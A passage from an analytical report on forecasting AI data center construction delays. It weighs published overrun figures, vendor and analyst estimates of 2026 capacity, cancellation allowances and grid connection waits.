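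Owners can also pay for overtime, spare equipment and temporary power to finish sooner. *Preventing multimillion dollar data centre losses through reporting*, from the consultancy STL Partners, estimates that each month of delay costs a developer $14.2 million, and that a three-month delay can cut a project's annual return from 17.1% to 12.6%. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW US data center more than $500 million over its life. Losses this large justify spending to build faster, but they also give developers a stronger reason to promise an early date, so a faster build doesn't necessarily mean a smaller overrun.

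### Colossus 1 and the other fast sites

The most famous fast build is Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, the first large data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to NVIDIA (2024), xAI and NVIDIA built the 100,000-chip system in 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days, according to R&D World.

xAI achieved this partly by skipping steps. Builders had quoted 18 to 24 months for a new site, so the company moved into an abandoned Electrolux factory. The factory had only 15 MW of power at first, and xAI leased generators and a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. At most four projects could do that at the same time, so a forecaster can't assume that everyone will copy it.

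The 122 days therefore exclude the construction of the shell and most of the wait for the grid. Without a promised date to compare them with, they also can't show whether the project was late. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that comparable clusters built by companies such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15 months.

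Colossus 1 is well known because it was fast, so it is a poor guide to the typical site. Meta is a clearer example of this problem. In 2025 it installed chips in fabric tents while the permanent buildings were still under construction, and one of these sites had the fastest opening in SynMax's sample. Meta's 11 projects were slower than average, so that site gives a misleading impression of how fast the company builds.

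Epoch AI's measured build times are less exposed to this problem because it chooses sites for their size, not their speed. It finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Its database grew from 13 US sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025 to 86 sites with about 44% by September 2026. But the database includes only sites with enough public evidence, and a stalled site has no build time to measure.

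Epoch AI assumes that a data center building starts operating five months after its roof is in place, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. It could therefore miss delays caused by slow wiring or testing inside a finished building.

In November 2025, Epoch AI published a range of 1 to 3.6 years from construction start to 1 GW. The first of its sites was not due to reach 1 GW until January 2026, so the range seems to consist mostly or entirely of forecasts. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for its second Colossus site. Abilene was forecast to reach 1 GW in July 2026 but did so around November, about 12 months after the range was published instead of eight.

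The fast sites show how quickly a project can move when its owner has an empty building, temporary power and plenty of money. They help set the early end of a delay distribution but are no reason to move the P50.

### Ansar's figures for finished data centers

Ansar told both Telecom Ramblings and Fierce Network that nine in ten data centers are late and that the average time overrun is 34%. He added that a two-year project therefore becomes, or nearly becomes, a three-year one. That is an exaggeration, since a 34% overrun extends 24 months to about 32, and a three-year build would be a 50% overrun.

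The figures come from Foresight's customers, who share the detailed schedules they keep in planning software such as Primavera P6. Foresight compares the baseline schedule with the actual finish, which is the right measurement for a reference class. Ansar says the baseline is set when the project is announced, but a schedule with thousands of linked tasks usually takes months to plan, so some baselines may be later and more realistic than the first public date.

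The 34% figure covers projects completed by 2022. Their average cost overrun was only 6%, which is another example of how poorly cost overruns predict delay. Ansar said that both figures had worsened for projects finished in 2023 and 2024, but he didn't give the updated numbers. He also gave no sample size, and customers can refuse to share their data. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, since companies may buy scheduling software because their projects run late or because they manage them carefully.

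Foresight has a commercial interest in the answer. Foresight (2025) advertises timelines up to 20% shorter for companies that use its software, and data centers provide about 40% of its business. The claim that nine in ten are late also resembles a common claim about construction. A Data Center Post article about the company's $25 million funding round says "nearly 90%" of large infrastructure projects finish late or over budget, and the share in Flyvbjerg's database is 91.5%. The 34% is more informative because it is specific to data centers and to time.

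A second vendor reports similar problems. nPlan's *The Data Center Delivery Problem* states that 88% of data center projects face delays before builders lay the foundations, and that 60% slip by more than three months. nPlan sells forecasts based on 750,000 past schedules from all kinds of projects, but doesn't say how many were for data centers. The dam curve from the previous section gives a 24-month plan a 60% chance of finishing more than three months late, which is almost the same as nPlan's second figure.

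Counts from outside the scheduling business can show much lower delay rates. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that just over a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were delayed. The definition of a delay may explain part of the gap, since a count of projects that miss their calendar year would leave out a slip from March to October.

SynMax's finding that builds have become faster and Ansar's claim that overruns have grown can both be true. Suppose a typical project once had a 24-month plan and took 30 months, an overrun of 25%. If developers now promise 18 months and take 25, the build is five months faster but the overrun is 39%. Forecasters need the overrun if they start from the promised date, but they can use build times directly if they start from the date of land clearing.

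### The Oxford–Marex white paper

In *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (April 2026), Ansar, Lezak and Wolf argue that delivered capacity lags years behind announced capacity. Oxford's Smith School produced the white paper jointly with Marex, a financial services company that trades and brokers energy and metals. Marex funds the research program and employs Wolf. The paper advises readers on commodity hedging, a service Marex sells.

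The paper takes regional totals from the property firms CBRE, JLL and Cushman & Wakefield, and divides the capacity delivered by the capacity expected. It doesn't follow a sample of projects from promise to completion.

| Market | Expected | Delivered | Share | What the expected figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, main markets | More than 3,000 MW | 1,748.5 MW | About 58% | Construction activity, 2024 |
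| Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin | 467 MW | 244 MW | About 52% | Forecast of new supply, 2024 |
| Europe | 937 MW | 655 MW | About 70% | Expected new supply, 2024–2025 |
| Asia-Pacific | About 4,200 MW | 1,600 MW | About 38% | Yearly average of a projection to 2030 |

None of these shares is an on-time rate. The North American share compares a year's growth in supply with everything under construction, some of which was probably due after that year. For the five European cities, the figure for delivered capacity covers only the first three quarters of 2024. If the fourth quarter matched the average of the first three, the share for the whole year would be about 70%.

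The figure for Europe as a whole has a more serious problem, because one of its sources is a February 2025 Reuters story forecasting a record year, which can't have recorded what builders delivered in 2025. The ratio therefore appears to divide 2024 deliveries by the 2025 forecast. If so, the 70% share measures expected growth rather than delay.

For Asia-Pacific, Ansar and colleagues took JLL's projection that capacity would grow from 32 GW to 57 GW by 2030 and spread the increase evenly over six years, or about 4.2 GW a year. If capacity instead grew by a constant percentage, the first-year increase would be about 3.2 GW. That change alone raises the share of projected growth that was delivered from 38% to about 50%. The delivered figure also comes from a different firm, whose definition of the market may not match JLL's. *Asia needs deeper energy markets* (Wolf, 2026) later described the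 38% as the share of "announced" capacity that the region delivered, but the calculation didn't use announcements.

The paper's best-known claim is that only 35–50% of announced capacity arrives on its original timeline. The paper gives no calculation or source for this range, and three of the four shares in its table are above 50%. The headline of the university's press release, *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (Oxford Smith School, 2026), reverses the claim by presenting the range as the share that is late.

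The paper's only count of late projects comes from another firm, Sightline Climate. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline estimated 30–50% of projects would be late in 2026. The press release gives a similar range, which may rest on Sightline's data, although the paper doesn't establish this. A forecaster shouldn't treat the two figures as independent confirmation.

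The paper also recommends that planners test a scenario in which 40–60% of announced capacity arrives two to three years late. This is far more pessimistic than the records of finished projects suggest. On the dam curve, a 24-month plan has about an 18% chance of finishing at least two years late. Some of the difference could come from announcements that developers never seriously intended to meet, which require a separate estimate.

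Ansar's view of what causes delays seems to have changed. In 2025 he told Fierce Network that the main risk was poor estimation, not power or supply chains, whose lead times planners already know. A year later, the white paper called grid connection perhaps the most acute bottleneck. The two views are compatible if planners know about the wait but leave it out of their dates. But a forecast for a new site depends on which cause matters more, because poor estimation should affect sites everywhere, while grid waits vary greatly between regions.

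### How much the choice changes a 24-month plan

The easiest test is to apply each mean overrun to the same plan.

| Record | Mean overrun | Average duration of a 24-month plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers finished by 2022 (Ansar) | 34% | 32 months |
| Energy projects without nuclear (Greig and colleagues) | 39% | 33 months |
| Large dams | 44% | 35 months |
| Nuclear plants | 65% | 40 months |

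The first three records differ by less than three months. This agreement is the best evidence that the infrastructure record applies to data centers, although the same researcher led the dam study and supplied the data center figure. The nuclear record would add at least five more months, but there is little reason to use it for data centers, except for a campus that plans to build its own reactor.

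The P80 is less certain. Ansar hasn't published one, but his two figures are enough to fix a lognormal curve. If *x* is actual duration divided by planned duration, and ln *x* has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

e^(μ + σ²/2) = 1.34, and μ / σ = 1.28

The first equation sets the mean overrun at 34%, and the second sets the share of late projects at 90%. The solution is σ ≈ 0.21 and a median of about 1.31. For a 24-month plan, the P50 is then 31 months and the P80 is 38, compared with 30 and 46 on the dam curve.

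Data centers may be late more often than dams but rarely by as much. That would make sense for a business that reuses designs and finds delays expensive. The difference could also come from comparing different sets of projects, since the 34% figure covers finished projects while Ansar's nine-in-ten figure refers to projects "in the current environment". Sites finished by 2022 were also much smaller than those now under construction. Even in mid-2024, the leading data centers had only 100,000 H100 equivalents, about a tenth of Abilene's total.

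### Weighting a large record against a close one

A forecaster may have records for hundreds of dams but only a handful of AI campuses. Pooling the records gives the dams nearly all the weight, while ignoring the dams makes the forecast depend on a few campuses that may be unusual.

A better method gives each record a weight according to how far its mean could be from the true mean for the new type of project. Let *s* be the standard error of a record's mean, which is the standard deviation of its overruns divided by the square root of the number of projects. The distant record has another source of error, because dams and data centers may differ however many dams there are. If τ is the likely size of that difference, the weight of the close record is:

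w = (1 / s_close²) / (1 / s_close² + 1 / (s_distant² + τ²))

Suppose nine finished AI campuses have a mean schedule overrun of 15% and a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. The standard error of the mean is 36 / √9, or 12 points. For the 239 dams, the mean is 44% and the standard error is about 4.5 points. The choice of τ is a judgment, but 20 points is reasonable because schedule overruns range from almost nothing for solar farms to 65% for nuclear plants.

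The nine campuses then get about 75% of the weight, so the blended overrun is 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 44%, or about 22%. At that rate, a 24-month plan takes about 29 months on average. Simple pooling would have given a 43% overrun and 34 months. As more campuses finish, their standard error shrinks and the dams get less weight.

The value of τ should be larger for less similar projects. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared 23 project types and found that IT projects have a uniquely high cost risk. That is a reason to leave software projects out of the blend, even though data centers house computers.

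For the P50 and P80, the forecaster should blend the probabilities and then read off the dates. If F(t) is the probability of finishing by month *t*, then:

F(t) = w × F_close(t) + (1 − w) × F_distant(t)

Foresight hasn't published a sample size, so nobody outside the company can calculate a standard error for its record. That record is more relevant to data centers than the other one, but the other has published data, so weighting the two equally is a reasonable compromise.

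| 24-month plan | P50 | P80 | P95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansar's data center figures | 31 months | 38 months | 45 months |
| Large dams | 30 months | 46 months | 70 months |
| Equal weights | 31 months | 41 months | 58 months |

The data center evidence therefore leaves the earlier P50 almost unchanged and lowers the P80 from about 45 months to the low 40s. It doesn't justify lowering the P80 to 38 months, because Ansar reports worse results since 2022. These dates, like the records behind them, apply only to projects that the developer finishes.

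### When to split a project into parts

A single reference class works best when the new project gets its power in much the same way as the projects in the class. Many AI campuses get their power differently from those projects. One may connect to an existing substation, another may wait for a new transmission line, and a third may build a gas plant. In such cases, it makes sense to forecast the building, the grid connection and the power plant separately.

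The UK study shows that grid connections can overrun by far more than buildings usually do. A developer who expects a connection in two years and waits three to eight has an overrun of 50% to 300%. According to the white paper, builders can finish a data center in 18 to 24 months, but it may then stand idle until the connection is ready. The promised date sometimes covers only the building, which is another reason to split the project into parts.

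Suppose the building, power plant and grid connection all have 24-month plans, and the forecaster wants the chance that the site opens by month 36. The data center curve gives the building a 74% chance of being ready by then. The energy record without nuclear gives the power plant a 66% chance. Suppose local evidence suggests 60% for the grid connection.

| What the site needs besides the building | Chance of opening by month 36 |
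|---|---|
| Grid connection only | 0.74 × 0.60 = 44% |
| Both the grid connection and the power plant | 0.74 × 0.60 × 0.66 = 29% |
| Either the grid connection or the power plant | 0.74 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.34) = 64% |

A power plant can thus raise or lower the chance of opening on time, depending on whether it can substitute for the grid connection or is needed in addition to it. At Colossus 1, the leased generators were a substitute, at least at the start. These calculations treat the delays as independent. If the same shortage affects both power sources, having a substitute helps less than the table shows. If the site needs both sources, a shared shortage makes it more likely that both are ready or both are late, so the chance of opening on time would rise above 29%, but never above 44%, the chance for a site that needs only the grid connection.

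Splitting the forecast also risks counting some delays twice. Foresight's schedules run to the end of the project, so its 34% probably includes some waits for power. Where possible, the estimate for the building should use a record that stops when the building is ready. If the site already has an energized substation with enough capacity, the forecaster can leave out the grid connection and estimate only the remaining work.

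## Deciding which announced projects to count

Many announced data centers will never open, so a forecaster can't apply the P50 and P80 to every project on a list. Research firms also disagree about which projects to list. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) puts the known US pipeline at about 45 GW of IT power, or roughly 54–63 GW of facility power using Epoch AI's ratios. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* describes a database with 372 GW across 886 campuses.

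The measured delay depends on which projects are counted. Early in 2026, SynMax thought that about 10 GW was likely to open in the United States that year. That is a third of the 30 GW or more that developers had at some point promised for 2026, but 44% of the 22.6 GW target in SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress*. Using the smaller total raises the on-time rate by 11 percentage points, even though the capacity expected to open is the same.

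### The estimates for 2026

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Sightline Climate, a company that sells data on energy projects. In February 2026 it was tracking 777 data centers larger than 50 MW, announced worldwide since 2024 and totaling 190 GW. Developers had promised to open at least 16 GW of this in 2026, across roughly 140 projects. Sightline estimated that 30–50% of that 16 GW was unlikely to open that year.

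Only about 5 GW of the 16 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW, or 69%, had only been announced, although construction typically takes 12–18 months. The 30–50% estimate therefore implies that some sites with no construction in February would open by December. According to Axios, Sightline thought this was possible only with "dramatic acceleration". Either the estimate was too optimistic or Sightline had missed some construction.

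Sightline also cited delays in 2025, but it is unclear whether it measured them by capacity or by number of projects. In its own announcement, Sightline says that 26% of expected capacity was late, while Latitude Media reports that 26% of 110 projects were. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes Sightline itself giving the figure for projects. Another 10% of projects pushed back their opening dates. If these were not already counted as late, the on-time rate was about 64% instead of 74%.

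SynMax compares satellite images with promised dates. On April 16, the Financial Times used SynMax's data to report that almost 40% of US projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* specifies that these delays were longer than three months. Sightline would therefore count a project that slips from December 2026 to February 2027 as late, but SynMax would not.

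OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy told the Financial Times that their projects were on schedule. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* points out that companies announce dates years ahead and then quietly move them, as Crusoe did at Abilene, so "on schedule" may refer only to the latest date.

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) uses schedules from Aterio, a data provider that tracks individual facilities through permits, official announcements and satellite images. In the past, 72% of data centers scheduled to open within the next four quarters opened on time. The bank expects about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and about 50% over the next two years. The 72% is a share of data centers, while the other two figures are shares of capacity, so part of the drop could come from large sites being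 late more often than small ones.

| Estimate | Projects covered | What counts as late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Sites over 50 MW worldwide, due in 2026 | Not open by the end of 2026 | 30–50% of capacity |
| Tom's Hardware, on SynMax's data | US projects due in 2026 | More than three months behind | About 40% of projects |
| Goldman Sachs, past record | Data centers due within four quarters | Not open on time | 28% of data centers |
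| Goldman Sachs, one year ahead | US capacity | Not open on time | About 40% of capacity |
| Goldman Sachs, two years ahead | US capacity | Not open on time | About 50% of capacity |

Despite their different definitions, all three forecasts are consistent with an on-time rate of about 60% one year ahead. The larger disagreement is over how much capacity to multiply by that rate. *Cancel Culture*, a Futurism article retelling a Bloomberg story, gives Sightline's US total for 2026 as 12 GW. SynMax's *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is* puts the market consensus at roughly 21 GW. At 60%, the first total gives about 7 GW of new capacity and the second about 13 GW.

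A forecaster could also apply the discount twice by mistake. Goldman Sachs describes 13.6 GW as "scheduled" for 2026, but that figure almost certainly includes the discount already. The 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter and the 11.5 GW the bank expects in the other three, after adjusting for delays, add up to 13.7 GW. The undiscounted schedule would be 11.5 / 0.6 + 2.2, or about 21 GW, which matches the consensus. Taking 60% of 13.6 GW would give a forecast of only about 8 GW.

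BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery* reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that 8.9 GW became operational in 2025, against demand of nearly 21.1 GW. The 42% ratio compares openings with what customers wanted rather than what developers had promised, so it is not an on-time rate.

Satellite images give some reason to use a lower on-time rate for dates two years away. Half of the projects promised for the fourth quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, according to SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026). Many of those due in late 2027 had not done so at the same stage. Early in 2026, 79% of all the 2027 targets SynMax tracked showed no land clearing. SynMax suspects that some companies chose 2027 as a placeholder to signal ambition without having to deliver soon.

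### How "unlikely in 2026" became "canceled"

Sightline counted a project as delayed even if it slipped only a few weeks past December, and the firm knew of only nine canceled projects. Yet on February 24, the day Sightline published the report, Hiar wrote that about a third of the data centers due in 2026 would be delayed "or may never be built at all".

On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's US figures in an article about US dependence on Chinese electrical parts. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) trace the later headlines to this article, although they note that Bloomberg didn't lead with the cancellation claim. On April 6, TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) summarized Bloomberg's headlines as reporting that up to half of the US data centers planned for 2026 were "delayed or canceled".

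Other outlets then mixed up the US and global figures. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* put "canceled" before "delayed" in its headline and gave planned US capacity as 12–16 GW, a range that combines the US total with the global one. TechSpot applied the global 16 GW to the United States alone and reported that another 16 GW had made no clear progress, whereas Sightline had said 11 GW. In October, the headline of KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) described nearly half of "all planned projects" as delayed or canceled, without mentioning 2026.

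A July report that repeats the original estimate adds no evidence for it. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes the estimate to Currence, which is Sightline's new name. *A letter from the co-founders* (Zou and Taylor) announced the change in June. The July figures are also the same as February's, including the 5 GW under construction, which should have changed after five months of building.

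### SemiAnalysis's objection

Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data center forecast. They argue that Sightline's list leaves out much of the real construction and includes many projects that could never have opened in 2026.

On the first point, they report that the two largest cloud companies together had more than 5 GW under construction at their own sites. That exceeds Sightline's total even without the many gigawatts that other developers were building to lease out.

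New developers reportedly often announce huge campuses before they have financing, a grid study or equipment on order. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. CloudBurst announced 1.2 GW in San Marcos, Texas, of which only 50 MW was due in 2026. Some public estimates list the whole 1.2 GW for that year, 24 times the capacity due.

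SemiAnalysis puts such projects in 2028 or later, so their delays don't affect its forecast for 2026. Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for the hyperscalers' own sites and by less than 5% for leased ones. Knuhtsen and colleagues also think local bans have had little effect on the capacity due in 2026. The first statewide ban would have been in Maine, where developers had planned less than 5 MW, but the governor vetoed it.

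They accept that serious projects slip. For example, they expect Oracle's New Mexico campus, which has funding and a customer, to receive its first power in 2029 instead of 2027. But they think most of the capacity in the headlines was never going to open in 2026.

SemiAnalysis benefits if investors distrust competing estimates, so its claims need checking against other data. Other counts support its claim that Sightline undercounts. Sightline found that nearly 6 GW opened worldwide in 2025, while Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone, and SynMax about 11 GW. Part of the gap comes from Sightline's rules, which exclude sites of 50 MW or less and those announced before 2024. MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) also reports more than 47 GW under construction worldwide, although that figure includes projects regardless of the year they will open and may count whole campuses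 that will open in phases.

The comparison with the two hyperscalers is weaker because Sightline's 5 GW covers only sites due in 2026, while Knuhtsen and colleagues don't limit their figure to that year.

Evidence is mixed on whether Sightline's list leans toward speculative projects. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) found that companies that had never built a data center were developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects, totaling 87 GW. Sightline's analyst told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers. But 26% of Sightline's projects were late in 2025, close to the 28% in Goldman Sachs' record, so the list wasn't unusually prone to delay that year. Its 2026 projects may be more speculative.

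The stability of SemiAnalysis's forecast is weaker evidence of its accuracy than the firm suggests. A forecast can stay the same because it is accurate or because the firm is slow to change it, and the only way to tell is to compare it with the capacity that opens. Knuhtsen and colleagues also count their prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026 as a success. But they were writing in June, when the prediction matched the company's guidance and its year-end results weren't yet available.

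SemiAnalysis's 1% revision is a change from its own earlier forecast, while SynMax's 40% measures delay against the dates developers promised, so both can be right. The objection is a good reason to reject the claim that half of 2026 capacity was canceled and to distrust Sightline's gigawatt totals. But it is no reason to trust developers' dates, and a forecast that starts from those dates still needs an on-time rate of around 60%.

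### What actually opened

SynMax provides the most useful check because it kept an old list of expected openings. On September 8, 2025, the data provider IIR Energy expected 168 projects totaling 11 GW to open by June 30, 2026. Only half of that capacity, 5.5 GW, opened on time. That on-time rate, for a forecast made less than ten months ahead, is worse than the rate Goldman Sachs expects a full year ahead.

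Yet about 10 GW opened in total. SynMax attributes 5.3 GW of this to projects that entered the database after September 8 (this and the capacity from projects already listed add up to slightly more than the total). Since construction usually takes more than a year, most of these projects were probably already under way but missing from the list. Accepting every listed date would have given a forecast of 11 GW, close to the actual total, because the missing projects roughly made up for the late ones. Halving the list to allow for delays, without adding anything for missing projects, would have given 5.5 GW, about half of what opened.

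SynMax records when construction ends, so the chips may have started working later. It also sells the forecasts it was testing. But the comparison uses a list of projects and a deadline fixed in advance, which the other estimates don't.

The full 2026 total will not be known until after December. The 10 GW in SynMax's test is about 1 GW a month, or 12 GW a year. That is between the 10 GW SynMax considered likely in April and Goldman Sachs' 13.6 GW. It is well above the 6 to 8.4 GW that Sightline's on-time range implies for its 12 GW US list.

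The property firm CBRE reports that total data center capacity in the primary markets reached 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026). This total includes data centers that opened years ago, so it is not a count of new openings.

### Allowing for projects that never open

Sightline counts nine cancellations among its 777 projects, only about 1%. But Sightline's founders, Zou and Taylor, estimate that roughly half of announced US capacity will never be built. SynMax gives a range of 25–65% for proposed projects. *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) cites a study by the Uptime Institute, a data center research group, that also points to about half.

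These figures are compatible because developers rarely announce that they have given up. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe companies withdrawing a proposal before a public vote and moving it to a friendlier county. According to Goldman Sachs, developers often apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site. Sightline's list also starts only in January 2024, so many projects that will fail haven't yet reached their promised dates. The nine cancellations are best treated as a minimum, and projects without a known outcome as censored.

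The estimate of one half covers announced capacity for every future year, so it shouldn't be applied to the projects due next year. Many of those already have a building, and a much smaller share of them will disappear.

Applications to build the same project in several places should be counted as one project. Suppose a developer applies for the same 500 MW campus in three counties and has a 60% chance of building it in one of them. The expected capacity is 300 MW, but counting three projects, each with a 60% chance, would give 900 MW. If the sites are listed separately and are equally likely, each should get a 20% chance.

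Political risk can also change these probabilities. The analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned US capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the November midterm elections (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Subtracting the 191 GW from the pipeline would be a mistake, because the figure measures capacity exposed to the risk and is not a forecast of cancellations.

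### Sorting projects by evidence

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by asking what each developer has already done:

1. Divide each campus into phases, and record the size and baseline date of each. CloudBurst's entry for 2026 would then be 50 MW instead of 1.2 GW.
2. Combine applications that are alternatives to one another.
3. Look for evidence of five things: control of the land, an agreement for power, permits, orders for equipment with long lead times, and visible construction.
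4. Give each stage a chance of ever being finished.
5. Give each stage a delay distribution for the projects that are finished.
6. Add an allowance for projects missing from the list.

Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past the riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably three, of land, power and permits. Equipment orders are further evidence because they require deposits, but they are less useful for predicting the opening date. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power equipment for AI, several times the capacity that opens in a year. Grid connection requests are weaker evidence still, since many are speculative.

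Visible construction is the best guide to when a project will finish. SynMax used satellite images to estimate the earliest and median completion dates for each project in its test. Of the 2.2 GW promised for a date before the earliest estimate, all but one 30 MW facility was late. Of the capacity promised for a date between the earliest and median estimates, 79% was late. In all, 7.5 GW was promised for a date before the median estimate, and 5.2 GW of that was late. Subtracting these figures from the test's totals leaves 3.5 GW with later promised dates, of which only about 0.3 GW was late. This implies that roughly 90% of that capacity was on time, although the inputs are rounded.

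A developer's experience matters more before construction begins. BloombergNEF estimates that hyperscalers take 5.3 years to develop a data center, including 3 years before construction, while other developers take 8.4 years, including 5.7 before construction. Construction therefore takes 2.3 years for hyperscalers and 2.7 years for other developers, a difference of about five months. Forecasters should give an inexperienced developer's project a lower chance of completion and a later start if it hasn't broken ground, but make only a small correction if it has.

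The expected capacity open by date *t* is the sum over all phases:

expected GW by *t* = Σ (size × chance of ever finishing × chance of finishing by *t*, if it finishes)

Suppose that on January 1, 2027, a list of announced projects includes 10 GW of capacity due by the end of that year. The chances that projects ever finish are judgments. The percentages for each year in the table below apply only to projects that finish.

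| Stage on January 1, 2027 | Size | Ever finished | Open by end of 2027 | Open by end of 2028 | Expected by end of 2027 | Expected by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building up, equipment arriving, power agreed | 5 GW | 98% | 90% | 100% | 4.4 GW | 4.9 GW |
| A year into construction, equipment ordered | 2 GW | 90% | 21% | 69% | 0.4 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Land, power and permits, but no construction | 2 GW | 60% | 0% | 21% | 0 | 0.3 GW |
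| Announcement only | 1 GW | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 GW | | | | 4.8 GW | 6.4 GW |

The 90% in the first row comes from SynMax's test. The second row assumes a 24-month plan that began in January 2026 and uses the equal blend of the data center and dam curves, which gives a 21% chance of finishing by month 24 and a 69% chance by month 36. The third row assumes that a 24-month build starts in January 2027, and the fourth assumes that nothing starts before 2028.

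The on-time rate for this list is 48%. If the forecaster keeps only the projects under construction, the list shrinks to 7 GW and the rate rises to 68%. If the forecaster instead adds another 10 GW of bare announcements, the rate falls to 24%, and about half of the listed capacity will never open. In all three cases the expected capacity by the end of 2027 is 4.8 GW. A forecaster therefore can't safely apply the on-time rate from one firm's list to another's.

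The 4.8 GW doesn't include projects missing from the list. In SynMax's test, missing projects supplied 5.3 GW for every 5.5 GW from listed projects that opened on time. The same ratio here would add about 4.6 GW, for a total of 9.4 GW. A more complete list needs a smaller allowance for missing projects, so the forecaster should estimate that allowance from old copies of the same list.

The guesses about speculative projects have little effect on the forecast for the next year. Raising the completion chance of projects that have only been announced from 25% to 50% adds no capacity before 2029. Lowering the completion chance in the first row from 90% to 80% removes about 0.5 GW from 2027. Checking chillers and substations at nearly finished sites therefore improves a one-year forecast more than reading press releases does.

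## Estimating the wait for a grid connection and local approval

The wait for a grid connection varies greatly by location. The 1 GW substation at Abilene took less than a year to build, while connections in Britain take three to eight years. A single national average is therefore of little use to a forecaster, who needs to know which utility a site depends on, how far its request has progressed and which other projects are waiting for the same line.

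### How a large-load request proceeds

The details differ between utilities, but a request usually goes through five steps:

1. Application. The developer gives the utility a location, a maximum demand and a schedule for reaching it, and pays a fee or deposit.
2. Study. Engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, or the voltage would drop too far, if another part of the grid failed.
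3. Agreement. The two sides settle who pays for new equipment, and the developer commits money in case the site never opens.
4. Upgrades. The utility builds a substation for the site and strengthens lines and substations farther away. The more distant work is called *network upgrades*.
5. Energization. The site receives its first power, often well below the full amount it asked for.

Announcements about faster connections often concern only the study. If the study takes 6 months, the agreement 3 and the upgrades 30, halving the study time cuts the total only from 39 months to 36.

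Much of the wait also overlaps with construction. If the developer starts a 24-month build when it signs the agreement in month 9, the building is ready in month 33 and stands idle for 6 months. A forecaster who added the 39-month wait to the construction time would predict an opening in month 63 instead of month 39.

### Why generator waits are a poor guide

Most published waits for a grid connection come from the separate interconnection queue for power plants. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), an annual report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compiles connection requests from US power plants and storage projects, but not from data centers. The American Public Power Association summarizes the latest edition, which the laboratory released in July 2026.

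| Generator record | Result | Use in a data center forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Active requests at the end of 2025 | 2,061 GW, down 10% in a year | None directly, since it counts supply |
| Capacity requested in 2000–2020 | 13% operating and 75% withdrawn by the end of 2025 | A reminder that queues can far exceed what developers build |
| Withdrawals after signing an agreement | More than 40% | A reason not to treat a signed agreement as certain |
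| Median time from request to agreement, 2025 | Well over 3 years | Poor, because the studies differ |
| Median time from request to operation | More than 5 years | Poor, because it includes building the power plant |

People misapply the five-year figure more often than any other. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) correctly gives it as the wait for power projects, but does so while discussing data center companies, which typically want their power within two years. A reader could easily mistake it for the wait for a data center.

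The five-year median for power plants is a poor guide to how long a data center will wait for a grid connection. A power plant's developer also has to find a buyer for the electricity, raise money and build the plant, so the grid doesn't cause the whole five years. Engineers also check whether the grid can carry a generator's power away, whereas for a data center they check whether it can deliver enough power to one place. The median also reflects past conditions, since a plant that opened in 2025 after five years joined the queue around 2020.

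Generators are waiting longer to connect to the grid. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) gives a median wait of less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, and Advanced Energy United (2026) puts it at 60 months in 2025. A sign of improvement is that weak projects are leaving the queue sooner. According to *Queues Are Healing* (Interconnection.fyi, 2026), projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months for those that withdrew in 2025. This doesn't show that the remaining projects are opening sooner.

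Waits to connect generators still affect data centers indirectly. The same utilities connect generators and data centers, often through the same substations, and a region that can't connect new power plants may have too little generation to serve new customers. A campus whose own power plant will also sell electricity to the grid may need both kinds of connection.

### Why waits are long and skewed

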